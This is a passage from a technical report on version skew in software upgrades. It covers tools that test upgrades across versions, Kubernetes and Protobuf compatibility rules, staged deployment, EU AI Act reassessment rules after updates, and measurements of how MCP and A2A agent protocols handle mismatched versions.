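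About 70% of the 123 failures had obvious symptoms such as crashes, which makes them easier to test for. But the figure may also reflect what users report, since a server that stops is easier to notice than bookmarks that are deleted early.

### Can ordinary tests catch these failures?

A test that runs only one version cannot reproduce a failure that occurs only with an upgrade, but the HDFS limits show that it can still give an indirect warning. Developers caught 42 of the 112 dated failures before release, through various kinds of testing and trial deployment, so work done before release can catch some version skew.

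The missing tests would also be fairly simple:

- All but 14 of the failures can appear between two consecutive major or minor releases. Another 9% of the total need releases that are two apart.
- More than half need only one worker machine, nearly all the rest need two, and a single case needs three.
- Close to 90% need no special timing and occur every time the same operations run on the same pair of versions.
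- Half appear when the system's ordinary stress test runs during an upgrade with default settings. Existing stress tests and unit tests together contain the operations that trigger more than 70%.

These shares probably make small tests look somewhat more effective than they are, because a failure that needs fifty machines and unlucky timing is harder to diagnose and so less likely to end up as a resolved bug report.

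Running two versions together is also not enough to catch upgrade failures. Cassandra, Kafka, Mesos and HDFS already had some upgrade tests, but close to 80% of Cassandra's upgrade failures were found after release, the highest share of the eight systems. Its developers had written the upgrade tests from scratch, separately from their much larger collection of ordinary tests, so the two versions did little while running together. One Cassandra developer called the coverage "really bad". A Kafka developer found that an upgrade test had skipped the versions in which a failure occurred.

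### DUPTester: existing tests run across an upgrade

Zhang and colleagues built DUPTester to reuse the ordinary tests. It simulates a three-machine cluster on one computer and tries a full-stop upgrade, a rolling upgrade, and a new machine joining an old cluster. Stress tests consist of commands a user could send, so DUPTester can run them unchanged in all three scenarios.

Unit tests are harder to reuse because they call the program's internal functions. DUPTester translates some of them into user commands. It also runs unit tests unchanged on the old version, then checks whether the new version can start from the data they leave behind. A crash, an exception or an error in the log counts as a failure.

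DUPTester found 20 previously unknown upgrade failures: 11 in Cassandra, six in HBase, two in the data warehouse Hive and one in Kafka. Fourteen crashed the upgraded machine, and developers had confirmed seven by the time of publication. Twelve came from incompatible data, and most of the rest from faults in the upgrade procedure or in outside libraries.

One of the Cassandra failures blocks both upgrade and rollback. Cassandra 4.0 aborts startup if it finds tables in a format it no longer supports, but only after writing entries to its log. Cassandra 3.11.4 cannot read those entries, so it also crashes when an operator reinstalls it, which a test of the upgrade alone would not reveal.

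When Zhang and colleagues tried DUPTester on 15 failures drawn at random from their own study, it reproduced five. The tool also raised four false alarms, three of them because the stress-testing program was incompatible with the other version. Which failures it can find depends on what developers have already thought to test.

### DUPChecker: format definitions compared without running anything

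Many systems define their message and file formats in separate files, and a library uses these definitions to generate the code that reads and writes the data. DUPChecker compares the definitions across versions and reports changes known to be dangerous, such as a new required field. It also looks for numbered lists whose positions the software saves, like the one in HDFS.

In seven systems, DUPChecker found 878 incompatibilities in library-defined formats, of which Zhang and colleagues classed 700 as errors and 178 as warnings. An error is certain to cause a failure if one version writes the affected data and the other reads it, but DUPChecker does not establish whether that ever happens in practice. The 878 are therefore not comparable with DUPTester's 20, each of which is a failure that someone observed. They are also concentrated, with 698 in Hive and the database Impala alone. (Zhang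 and colleagues write in one place that developers confirmed close to 300, and in another that the HBase and Impala teams confirmed all of theirs, which would be 468.)

The search for numbered lists, a rarer kind of data, found only two new bugs and six places where a future change could cause one.

DUPChecker takes few resources to run, but the formats it can check account for only nine of the 77 mismatches in the study, because most systems use hand-written code for their more complicated data. It also cannot detect changes in meaning. Similar checkers were already available as free software when Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs, and the number of incompatibilities suggests that the developers of these systems had not been using them.

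### UpFuzz: random workloads and compared answers

Fuzzing tests software by generating large numbers of semi-random inputs, keeping the ones that cause something new to happen, and varying them further. Han and colleagues applied it to upgrades in UpFuzz, presented in May 2026. The main obstacle is that upgrades are slow. An HDFS upgrade took 145 seconds with a minimal workload, so one test cluster could complete fewer than 600 in a day, and a fuzzer has to be selective about which inputs it tests with an upgrade.

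Most fuzzers prioritize inputs that make the program execute a new branch of its code. Han and colleagues use an old Cassandra bug to show why this works poorly for upgrade testing. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, a request for one row could return two. This happened only if a user had deleted the table's last column and a row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block. The old version executed the same branches whether or not these conditions held, so branch coverage could not guide a fuzzer toward them.

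UpFuzz instead examines the data in memory just before the old version saves it. It goes through these steps:

1. It generates a configuration and a series of commands, and runs them on a cluster with the old version.
2. It records unusual properties of the data to be saved, for example that two names are equal or that an item is the last in its block. It also records rare combinations of these properties.
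3. It gives preference to data whose definition in the program differs between the two versions.
4. It always performs the upgrade if the input produced something new, and skips some of the other upgrades.
5. It sends the same queries to both versions and compares the answers.

The last step can catch a silent mismatch, which DUPTester would miss because it looks for crashes and error messages. Like the check that exposed Ethereum's hidden split, this step takes extra computing because two versions have to compute the answer.

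UpFuzz found 15 new data-format bugs in stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crash the cluster, four lose or corrupt data, and the other five cause failed or wrong reads. Developers have confirmed eight and fixed three of those. One of the Cassandra bugs makes deleted data return after the upgrade, as a row did in F1's hypothetical example. It occurs if a user has created a row and an index, emptied the table and then removed the index.

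DUPTester could trigger only two of the 15, both of which occur in any upgrade. A version of UpFuzz without the analysis of data formats found eight of them within 24 hours. The full version reproduced the misnumbered HDFS list after an average of 5.3 hours, and the simpler version took 18.4 hours. DUPTester did not find it.

Han and colleagues tested only full-stop upgrades, using one machine for Cassandra and three for each of the other two systems. These tests don't cover mismatches in messages between old and new machines, which made up 40% of the incompatibilities in the earlier study. One of the 15 bugs took 120 hours to appear, so a day of testing without failures is weak evidence that an upgrade is safe. Adapting UpFuzz to another system takes a graduate student about two weeks.

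| | DUPTester | DUPChecker | UpFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Runs existing tests across an upgrade | Compares format definitions | Runs generated workloads and compares both versions' answers |
| New findings | 20 failures in 4 systems | 878 incompatibilities in 7 systems, plus 2 bugs in numbered lists | 15 data-format bugs in 3 systems |
| Rolling upgrades | Yes | Covers message formats, but runs no upgrade | No |
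| Silent changes of meaning | Mostly missed | Missed | Found if they alter an answer |
| Main limit | Reproduced 5 of 15 known failures | Covers formats behind 9 of 77 known mismatches | Small clusters, long runs |

All three tools compare versions of the same system, whose developers control both versions. A company that combines software from several projects has to test combinations that no single project is responsible for.

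### Failures between different systems

Tang and colleagues studied 120 failures between pairs of seven open-source systems, including the data-processing systems Spark and Flink. They randomly sampled 360 of the 1,428 serious, resolved issue reports that mentioned at least two of the systems, and kept those describing failures caused by interactions between the systems. In one failure, HDFS gave the size of a compressed file as −1, and Spark jobs failed because Spark required every size to be zero or more.

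Some of these failures may not be version skew, since HDFS and Spark could have treated −1 differently from the start. Tang and colleagues observe that many such discrepancies arise as the software evolves, but they do not count them. Their study is therefore evidence about mismatched assumptions in general and how little testing takes place at the boundary between two systems.

Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involve another system that Spark depends on, and each of those tests uses one fixed version of that system. Chen (2021) explains in *A Pilot Study of Cross-System Failures* that Spark contains a separate adapter for each of several versions of Hive. A test with one version of Hive therefore leaves the other adapters untested.

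Tang and colleagues tested how Spark and Hive exchange data by writing 422 values through the systems' interfaces and reading them back, sometimes through the other system. Half of the values were deliberately invalid, to check whether both systems rejected them in the same way. The tests exposed 15 discrepancies. In one, Spark could not read small whole numbers that it had written in a particular file format. Developers had acknowledged nine of the discrepancies by the time of publication, though they considered only two to be bugs. An administrator could avoid eight of the 15 by changing the default settings.

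Fixes often did not address the cause. In 46 of the 115 failures with a code fix, developers added a check or better error handling on one side without changing how the systems interacted. For example, Spark's developers fixed the problem with compressed files by accepting −1 as a size. Developers of other programs that read file sizes from HDFS may have to discover the same convention themselves.

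### The share of incidents that involve mismatched data

Four studies give some idea of how much of the overall trouble is of this kind, although each counts something different:

| Sample | Share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 198 random failures in open-source systems | 7 failures (4%) | Upgrade failures of any kind |
| 597 public post-mortems of cloud outages | 16% | Outages that involved a hardware or software upgrade |
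| 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon | 11 incidents (20%) | Failures between systems |
| 112 serious Azure incidents caused by software bugs | 21% | Conflicting assumptions about data formats |

Upgrade failures make up a small share of all failures in the first row and larger shares in the samples of serious incidents. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that upgrade failures are unusually severe.

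*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) is the study closest to version skew. It examined every high-severity incident caused by a software bug in Microsoft's Azure cloud services over about six months in 2018. In some of them, frequent updates had left components with conflicting assumptions about the same data. For example, one service used to report success and return an empty list when a search found nothing. A change made it return a "not found" error instead, which broke the programs that relied on it.

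About 60% of these format incidents involved messages between services and 40% involved shared files or tables, the reverse of the proportions in the open-source study. The difference is plausible because a cloud provider runs many services that call one another, while Zhang and colleagues studied single systems that mostly reread their own data. A test that checks only whether a new version can load old files would suit the open-source systems better than Azure.

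The 21% is a share of the Azure incidents caused by software bugs, though Tang and colleagues cite it as a share of Azure's cloud incidents. Software bugs caused about 40% of the total, so the figure amounts to roughly 24 of 280 high-severity incidents, or 8%. Microsoft also uses tools that remove many other kinds of bug before release, which raises the share of the kinds that remain.

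## Operating practice: how engineers limit version differences

Teams cannot test every mixture of versions, so they restrict which versions may run together and split risky changes into steps that neighbouring versions can handle. AWS and the projects behind Kubernetes and Protocol Buffers, a message format from Google, publish their rules for doing this, with reasons and examples but no figures for how many failures the rules prevent. The closest evidence is indirect and not very encouraging, because many of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied came from bugs in the conversion code.

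### How far apart the parts of Kubernetes may be

The parts of a Kubernetes cluster communicate through a central program, the API server, and large clusters run several copies of it. On each worker machine, a program called the kubelet starts and stops the software that the cluster runs. Kubernetes numbers its minor releases 1.35, 1.36 and so on. Its policy for 1.36 (1.37 has since come out) keeps the copies of the API server within one release of each other and sets these limits for the other parts:

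| Part | Newer than the API server | Older than the API server |
|---|---|---|
| Kubelet | Never | Up to three releases |
| kube-proxy, which directs network traffic on each machine | Never | Up to three |
| Scheduler and controllers, which decide what runs where | Never | Up to one |
| kubectl, the administrator's command-line tool | Up to one | Up to one |

Operators upgrade the API server first, then the scheduler and controllers, and the kubelets last or not at all, because the developers of a new API server know how every older kubelet behaves but can't anticipate future ones. Operators are not allowed to skip a release when upgrading the API server, even in a cluster that runs only one copy of it.

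An upgrade temporarily narrows these limits. While some API servers run 1.35 and others 1.36, a kubelet may connect to either, so it must be no newer than 1.35 and no older than 1.33. A kubelet can run 1.36 only after every API server runs 1.36.

An operator who uses the full allowance also has to upgrade the kubelets before upgrading the API server again. If the API server is on 1.36 and the kubelets are on 1.33, upgrading the API server to 1.37 would leave the kubelets four releases behind. The kubelet's limit used to be two releases. Kubernetes' *KEP-3935* proposed testing and supporting a third, partly because the project supports each release for about a year. With a limit of three, an operator can take the central parts through a year's releases and upgrade the worker machines once. However, every new API server then has to work with one more old kubelet version.

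The policy states what the project supports. F1's leases went further, because a server that fell behind shut itself down.

### Message formats that tolerate unknown fields

The Protocol Buffers guide *Proto Best Practices* assumes that clients and servers never change version at exactly the same moment, and that operators may roll back either one. In Protocol Buffers, a developer defines a message as a list of fields, each with a name and a number. The binary form of the message contains the numbers but not the names.

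Suppose the web shop adds field 7, a gift message, to its orders. A program on the old version, whose definition lacks field 7, opens an order to correct the address. It keeps the contents of the unknown field and writes them back when it saves the order. According to Protobuf's *Language Guide (proto 3)*, the program loses the contents if it converts the message to JSON or builds a new message by copying the fields it knows one at a time.

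Several of Protobuf's rules address failures like those in earlier incidents:

- Never reuse the number of a deleted field. Old messages may survive in a log, and old code may still be running on another server, as it was at Knight Capital. Developers can mark the number as reserved so that nobody takes it by accident.
- Almost never change a field's default value. Programs built before and after the change read the same empty field differently, which is how Kafka's retention time and GitHub's "private" setting went wrong. One version of the language, proto3, removed the option of setting defaults.
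- Never add a required field, as HDFS's developers did.
- Avoid a yes/no field if there might later be a third state. A list of named values, starting with "unspecified", leaves room for one. The shop's "review" field would have been safer as such a list, with separate values for "cleared" and "suspicious".

Ignoring an unknown field is harmless only if the message means the same without it. If a new order program adds a field that says "do not ship", an old shipping program will ignore it and send the parcel. Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building blockchains, instead rejects fields it does not recognise. Its *ADR 044* warns developers that adding a field to a transaction message, which Protobuf's rules allow, makes older nodes return an error. For a shared ledger, rejecting unknown fields is probably the better choice, since a node that ignored part of a transaction could compute a different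 result from other nodes.

### Renaming a field that ten servers share

AWS divides a format change into two releases. The first, Prepare, lets every server read the new format while all still write the old one. The second, Activate, makes them write the new format. In the heartbeat example, Prepare makes every server tolerate a ten-second gap between signals while still sending one every five seconds, and Activate lengthens the sending interval. Adding a final release that removes the old format gives the full expand-and-contract sequence.

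Take ten servers that share a store of customer records in JSON, and a team that wants to rename the field "phone" to "mobile". JSON carries field names, so the servers have to agree on them. (In Protobuf's binary form, the same rename would not affect stored data at all.) Suppose the team did it in one release, and k servers had been upgraded. If one server chosen at random saves a record and another reads it, the chance that they use different names is

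2 × (k/10) × (1 − k/10),

which is 18% with one server upgraded and 50% with five. The upgraded servers would also find no phone number in any older record.

The safe sequence takes three more releases after the current one (release 1). Whenever a server saves a record, it stores the number under one name and removes the other.

1. The team installs release 2, which reads both names and writes "phone". Rollback to release 1 is safe, because every record still says "phone".
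2. The team confirms that all ten servers run release 2 and waits a few days. Rollback to release 1 is still safe, for the last time.
3. The team installs release 3, which reads both names and writes "mobile". Rollback to release 2 is safe. Rollback to release 1 is unsafe as soon as one record says "mobile".
4. The team confirms that all ten servers run release 3, then runs a job that rewrites the remaining "phone" records. Rollback to release 2 is safe, but the servers would go back to writing "phone" and the team would have to repeat the job.
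5. The team installs release 4, which reads and writes only "mobile". Rollback to release 3 is safe. Rollback straight to release 2 is unsafe while any server is on release 4, which cannot find a number under "phone".

To undo everything, the team would go back one release at a time and rewrite all the records to "phone" before reinstalling release 1.

The waiting period in step 2, which AWS calls the bake period, exists because no single rollback can reverse both Prepare and Activate. The confirmation is just as important because, from step 3 onward, any server still on release 1 would treat customers with a "mobile" field as having no phone number. Many deployment tools, including AWS's CodeDeploy, can report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so the engineer in charge of a protocol change in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, checked every server at the end of each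 phase.

AWS also rehearses the change on a test fleet. Its engineers upgrade half of the fleet, then the rest, and then roll back in the same two stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once.

### Switches that wait for the last machine

Developers can ship new behaviour switched off, so that activating it takes a change of setting instead of a new release. Operators turn it on when every machine can handle it, and turning it off again is quicker than reinstalling software.

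Protobuf's guidance for widening a number field from 32 to 64 bits is to change the definition first but keep writing only values that fit in 32 bits until every program that uses the message has the new definition. If developers write larger values too early, a program with the old definition discards the bits that don't fit, so a file size of 4,294,967,301 bytes arrives as 5. Protobuf's documentation advises against such changes when the definition is public, because its owner can't know when the last outside program has been updated. Blockchain developers and website owners have the same problem.

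A switch helps only if turning it on depends on whether the machines are ready. Knight's reused flag was effectively on a timer, because orders carrying it would arrive when the exchange's program opened, whether or not the eighth server was ready. A switch also takes time to spread, so for a while it is on for some machines and off for others. Every machine still has to be able to read both forms, so a switch can replace Activate but not Prepare.

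### Keeping a client on the version it started with

A site can avoid many mixed-version races by matching each page with the server version that produced it. The page attaches its version number to every request, and a router sends the request to a server on that version. In the discount example, an old page's requests would always reach an old server, and the customer would pay $90 before, during and after the upgrade.

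Old servers have to keep running until the last old page closes, and someone has to decide how long to allow. A customer who leaves a page open for a week would keep using a server without that week's security fixes. Both versions share the same database, so changes to stored data still need the slow sequence even when pages and servers match.

AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* suggests blue/green deployment to teams that want more control over a release. Operators run the new version in a second environment and then move traffic to it. Without version matching, a page that a user opened before the move will then call the new servers. Kubernetes requires operators to move running programs off a machine before a minor upgrade of its kubelet, so that no program runs across two versions. Fixing an AI model's version also keeps work on one version, but only until the provider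 retires it.

### Canary releases create the mixture they test

In a canary release, operators install a change on a few machines first and watch them. According to Graphite, a company that makes code-review tools, each stage of Amazon's version begins with "one box", such as a single virtual machine, and the pipeline stops the release and rolls it back automatically if that box's measurements worsen. The rolling replacement that follows typically covers no more than 33% of the machines at a time, which leaves enough capacity to serve customers.

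A canary creates version skew. When one server in ten runs the new version, the formula above gives an 18% chance that the server saving a record and the server reading it run different versions, up from zero. When a third of the servers run it, the chance is 44%. Graphite considers this a benefit, because the mixed period tests compatibility in both directions with real traffic. The NYSE found its first mismatch this way, on a single trading unit.

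Monitoring only the new machine can mislead operators. In the shared-cache failure that Ostrow described, every error appeared on the old version, so a pipeline that compared the two groups would have rated the new version healthier and continued the release. Operators therefore need to compare the whole service with its state before the release.

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, points out that releasing gradually reduces the number of customers a fault affects but does not make the fault less likely. It reduces that number only if operators leave enough time between steps, in hours or in requests, for faults to appear. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the canary handles 1,000 requests an hour, it takes about 30 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. The requests must also be of the kind that triggers the fault. Knight's staged installation tested almost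 nothing because no flagged orders were arriving yet.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

The practices so far prevent particular mismatches. A cap on how fast a system can send things out limits the damage from any fault, including a mismatch nobody anticipated, because it works without information about versions. The damage is then at most about the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the system. If a shop normally sends 100 parcels an hour, caps the rate at 150 and can stop within two hours, a fault can send at most 300 parcels. Knight had such limits, but nothing enforced them on the router.

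A cap only catches excess volume. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 orders a day, 20 of them suspicious, and the new order program runs with the old shipping program. The warehouse sends the 20 suspicious orders and holds the other 980. Shipments fall by 98%, so a cap never triggers, but an alarm for unusually low volume would go off quickly. Neither the cap nor the alarm would detect the discount race, which changes prices but not volumes. The shop would need a second calculation of the price to detect it, much as Ethereum's nodes each compute the same transaction.

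An automatic response that halts a release leaves old and new versions running together. Rolling back can spread the fault, as it did at Knight, or leave bad data behind. Stopping the output interrupts the service but ends the harm in either case, so it is the safest response when nobody yet knows the cause. The limit should sit outside the systems it guards, so that a bad release cannot change both at once.

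### What the EU AI Act requires when one part changes

The practices above are voluntary for most companies, but some changes to AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk will have legal consequences. These systems include many used in hiring, education, medical devices and critical infrastructure. Their providers must show that they meet the Act's high-risk requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the same edition, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples and is slightly broader, covering changes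 that "may affect" compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment of a substantially modified system, even if the same customer goes on using it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are exempt.

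Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all a provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

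These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or the reassessment rule. Systems already on the market at those dates come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An update to one part could therefore bring an older system under these requirements.

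The AI Act assesses one system at a time, so, like component tests, it can miss version skew. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A scores each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds, partly based on C's output. A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer patient data, following a plan it had declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

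The update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were validated on the old scores, and C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. If the recalibration lowers a patient's score, for example, C will alert the nurses only after the patient has deteriorated further. This is a semantic mismatch, because the score has the same format but a different meaning. Schnurr considers it unclear where in such a chain the modification lies and who is responsible for it. The Act also contains little on how vendors should notify each other of changes. The written agreements between suppliers could fill part of this gap if they covered recalibrations.

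Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool may also count as a substantial change, depending largely on whether the first assessment anticipated it. A vendor that describes its future updates broadly may therefore avoid later reassessments. General-purpose assistants have no such assessment, so it is less clear whether changing the tools or prompts of an AI agent built on one counts as substantial.

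Small updates can also add up to a large change even if none is substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check of their combined effect, while keeping routine updates outside the regime. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules on updates. A periodic check would address one system's drift from the version that was assessed. To catch the hospital's problem, it would have to cover all four systems together, in the versions actually running.

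## Measurements of agent protocols when versions disagree

AI agents connect to tools and to each other through protocols with version numbers, so software can refuse a partner whose version does not match. Whether it does depends on when it checks the number. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) tested official software kits against a partner that advertised a false version. Both forms of MCP, which connects agents to tools, refused the partner within about 4 milliseconds. The client for A2A, which agents use to delegate tasks to each other, accepted a partner claiming version 99.0.0 and completed its tasks without a warning. Neither protocol's version number specifies what a task or field means, so two systems can pass the version check and still interpret the same task or field differently.

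### From a handshake to a version on every request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project names the protocol's revisions by date and says it changes the date only when a revision breaks compatibility with earlier ones. Up to the revision of November 25, 2025, a client (the agent's side) and a server (the tool's side) began with a handshake that set the version for the whole session. The client proposed a version, the server replied with one it supported, and the client acknowledged it.

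The revision of July 28, 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) requires every request to include its protocol version, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately. A server that does not support the version must return an error listing the versions it supports, so the client can retry with one of those. A client can also check in advance by sending a server/discover request, which every server must answer.

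The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives scale as the main reason for the change. Any machine behind a load balancer can now handle any request without shared session records. The change also suits rolling upgrades, because the same machine handles the request and checks the version.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists further incompatible changes. A tool sometimes needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call, such as confirmation before it deletes data. Under the old revisions, the server sent its own request to the client over a connection that both kept open. Under the new one, the server returns a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Every result must now include a field showing whether it is complete. Old servers do not send this field, so clients must treat a result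 without it as complete.

### How old and new MCP software fall back to each other

Some programs support only one of the two forms, and others support both. The specification sets out what happens in each pairing:

| Client supports | Server supports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Old only | Works, after the client falls back to the handshake |
| Both | New only | Works |
| Old only | Both | Works under the old rules |
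| Old only | New only | Fails, and the client cannot move up |
| New only | Old only | Fails, sometimes without a clear error |

The last pairing is the most dangerous. The old server may reject the request or never reply, but if the same kind of request exists in both revisions, it may also process the request under the old rules, which would be a semantic mismatch within the protocol. The specification recommends that clients of local tools send server/discover first so that the failure is at least predictable.

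A client that supports both the old and new forms has to work out which kind of server it has reached. Over the web, it sends a new-style request and reads any error that comes back. An error defined in the new revision means the server is new. Any other client-error response means the server is old, and the client starts a handshake. With a local tool, the client also treats a timeout as a sign of an old server, so it could presumably mistake a slow new server for an old one.

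The specification calls for clients to remember the answer to server/discover for the whole web address, which works if every machine there runs the same release. During a rolling upgrade, a client could reach an upgraded machine first, treat the whole server as new, and send its next request to a machine that supports only the handshake. It can test again after a failure, but the second test may reach either kind of machine. Operators could avoid this by upgrading in two releases, as AWS does for format changes. The first would handle new-style requests but still answer server/discover as an old server does. The second would announce the new revision once every machine had the first.

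Developers can also skip the version check by setting a client to the new revision in advance. According to *Protocol versions*, part of the manual for Model Context Protocol's Python kit, the client then sends no opening request and does not check what the server supports. If operators later roll the server back to a release from before July 2026, the client keeps sending it new-style requests.

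Mixed versions are normal for now. The project's main kits (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the new revision on the day of its release, but *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes support in Anthropic's own products as still rolling out. Varshney, who measured on August 10, writes that nearly all deployed MCP software still used the old handshake. The official Python client tries the new revision first, whereas the official beta manual for the TypeScript client gives the old handshake as the default. Two agents built with official kits can therefore use the same server under different revisions.

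### What A2A 1.0 broke

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills and how to reach it. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed on March 12, 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, warns that almost everything in guides from 2025 is now wrong in its details, including his own. The changes include:

| Item | Earlier releases | Version 1.0 |
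|---|---|---|
| Address in the card | One "url" field | An ordered list of interfaces, each with its own address and protocol version |
| Request that sends a message | message/send | SendMessage |
| State of a running task | "working" | "TASK_STATE_WORKING" |
| Type of a message part | A "kind" field names it | The name of the content field shows it |

These changes are mostly to names and structure, so a program on the wrong version is likely to fail visibly rather than misread the message.

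A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a client to state its version in a header on every request. The agent must then apply that version's rules or return a VersionNotSupportedError. If the header is missing, the agent must assume version 0.3. MCP's Python SDK similarly treats a web request without a version header as an old one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Serving legacy clients*. Both rules make sense because old software was not built to send the header, but a new client that omits it by mistake also gets the old rules.

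The header also shows an agent which versions its clients still use, something the owner of a public Protocol Buffers definition cannot see. The agent's owner can therefore wait until requests in an old version stop before dropping support for it.

An agent can serve old and new clients by offering interfaces for both versions, if its software kit supports both. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* notes that the 1.0 label applies to the specification, not to the kits that implement it. Ghumare reports that the JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification. The first Java release for 1.0 deliberately dropped support for 0.3, so agents built on it could not serve older clients. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released* still listed support for both versions as planned work.

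### A partner that claims a false version

Varshney measured the overhead of establishing contact between two agents in several scenarios, including the false version. He tested MCP in its old and new forms, A2A 1.0, and ACP, an agent protocol from IBM that merged into A2A in August 2025 but remains in use. For each, he ran the official Python client against a small server built with the same project's kit. The server's only function returned whatever it received. He ran each combination 50 times after five warm-up runs and reported medians.

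In the false-version scenario, the MCP servers advertised only a version dated 2099-01-01, and the A2A server's card claimed 99.0.0.

| Protocol | Outcome | Median time to refusal or readiness |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, old handshake | Refused, with an error naming the version | 3.7 ms |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Refused, with an error naming the version | 4.2 ms |
| A2A 1.0 | Completed the task, no warning | 3.0 ms |
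| ACP | Not testable, because its descriptions have no protocol version field | – |

The A2A client followed the specification, under which clients choose the first interface in the card whose transport they support. This rule does not mention the version. The client then sent its own version, 1.0, with the task, and the server accepted the task because it did support 1.0. The version on the card was also malformed, since A2A versions on cards should have two numbers, not three.

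The experiment therefore shows that the client does not check the card's claim, but it does not show that this causes harm. Varshney did not test an incompatible A2A server. The specification requires such a server to reject the first task message, so the failure would occur during the work instead of at first contact.

The 50 runs establish the timing precisely but add little to the finding about acceptance, because the same code given the same false card will presumably do the same thing each time. The test setup also limits how far the result carries over. Client and server ran on one Apple computer, the server had a single trivial function, no login was required, and no language model took part. Varshney tested only one version of each kit, and a later A2A kit could compare the versions and warn the developer without any change to the protocol.

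### Late checks and misplaced blame

A late version check makes a failure more disruptive and harder to explain. Suppose the web shop has an agent that arranges deliveries through the agents of several courier companies. It reads their cards, chooses one, promises the customer delivery on Friday and sends the task, and only then gets a version error from the courier's agent. Neither the courier nor the parcel is at fault, but if the shop's software reports only that the task failed, the model may try again, switch to a more expensive courier or tell the customer that nobody delivers to that address. Varshney describes such a failure as "attributed to the wrong layer". He presents this as a consequence of the design and did not measure how often it happens.

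How useful an error is depends on what it contains. MCP's version error lists the supported versions, so software can choose one and retry without a person or model interpreting the error. In another of Varshney's scenarios, the server sent a truncated description of itself. The A2A client's error included the address of the faulty card, while ACP's gave only a position in the text, without indicating which agent had sent it.

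A2A 1.0 also introduced a failure that appears even later, while the agent is working. An agent that reports progress may send either one direct reply or a task followed by updates. The official server software tolerated a mixture of the two under 0.3, but under 1.0 it raises InvalidAgentResponseError. Ghumare calls this the most common break when developers move real agents to the new version. The error's name suggests that the agent's response is at fault, although the agent may be responding exactly as it did before the upgrade.

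The shop's agent could avoid the late failure by comparing the version on the card with its own before it chooses a courier. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture that does something similar on a larger scale, discarding providers with an incompatible protocol before it ranks the rest, but the paper reports no test results.

An early check can give the wrong result if its information is wrong. In Varshney's test, a client that trusted the card would have rejected a server that worked. The check's rules can also be out of date. MuleSoft's *Agent Network Best Practices*, a guide for a platform that links companies' agents, requires cards to declare a version in the 0.3 family, so a check based on that rule would reject a card that declared only 1.0. Since A2A agents must check the header on every request, a client could also test compatibility by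 first sending a harmless request, such as one that lists its own tasks. This would take one extra exchange but would not depend on the card.

### Stale descriptions of other agents

Clients save time by reusing saved descriptions instead of fetching them each time. On a simulated network with a 50-millisecond round trip, an A2A client took 61 milliseconds to fetch a card and confirm the skill it needed, and 2 milliseconds with a saved card. The old MCP handshake took 230 milliseconds on every connection because that version of the protocol had no way to reuse earlier answers. The new version took 122 milliseconds at first contact, and under 7 milliseconds when the client reused everything it had saved.

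A client's saved copy of an agent's description, called a card, can go out of date when the agent changes. Varshney objects that A2A gives the client no efficient way to detect this other than fetching the card again. The specification partly addresses the problem with ordinary web caching. The server should state how long a card remains valid and attach a short label, called an ETag, that changes with the card. Once the saved copy has expired, the client sends the label back, and the server returns the card only if it has changed. This avoids downloading an unchanged card, but the client must still send a request, and changes can go unnoticed until the saved copy expires.

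The label can also fail to show that a card has changed. A2A Protocol allows the server to derive the label from the card's content or from the version number that the agent's developers assign. If the server uses the version number and the developers forget to raise it after rewriting a skill's description, the server reports that nothing has changed and the client keeps the old text. Kafka's developers also forgot to raise a version number after changing a data format.

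In the new MCP revision, a server attaches a lifetime to its list of tools. Varshney's test server set it to one hour, so a client that fetched the list at noon could keep using it until 1 p.m., even if a tool changed at 12:01. Clients can subscribe to notices of changes to the list, but they do not have to.

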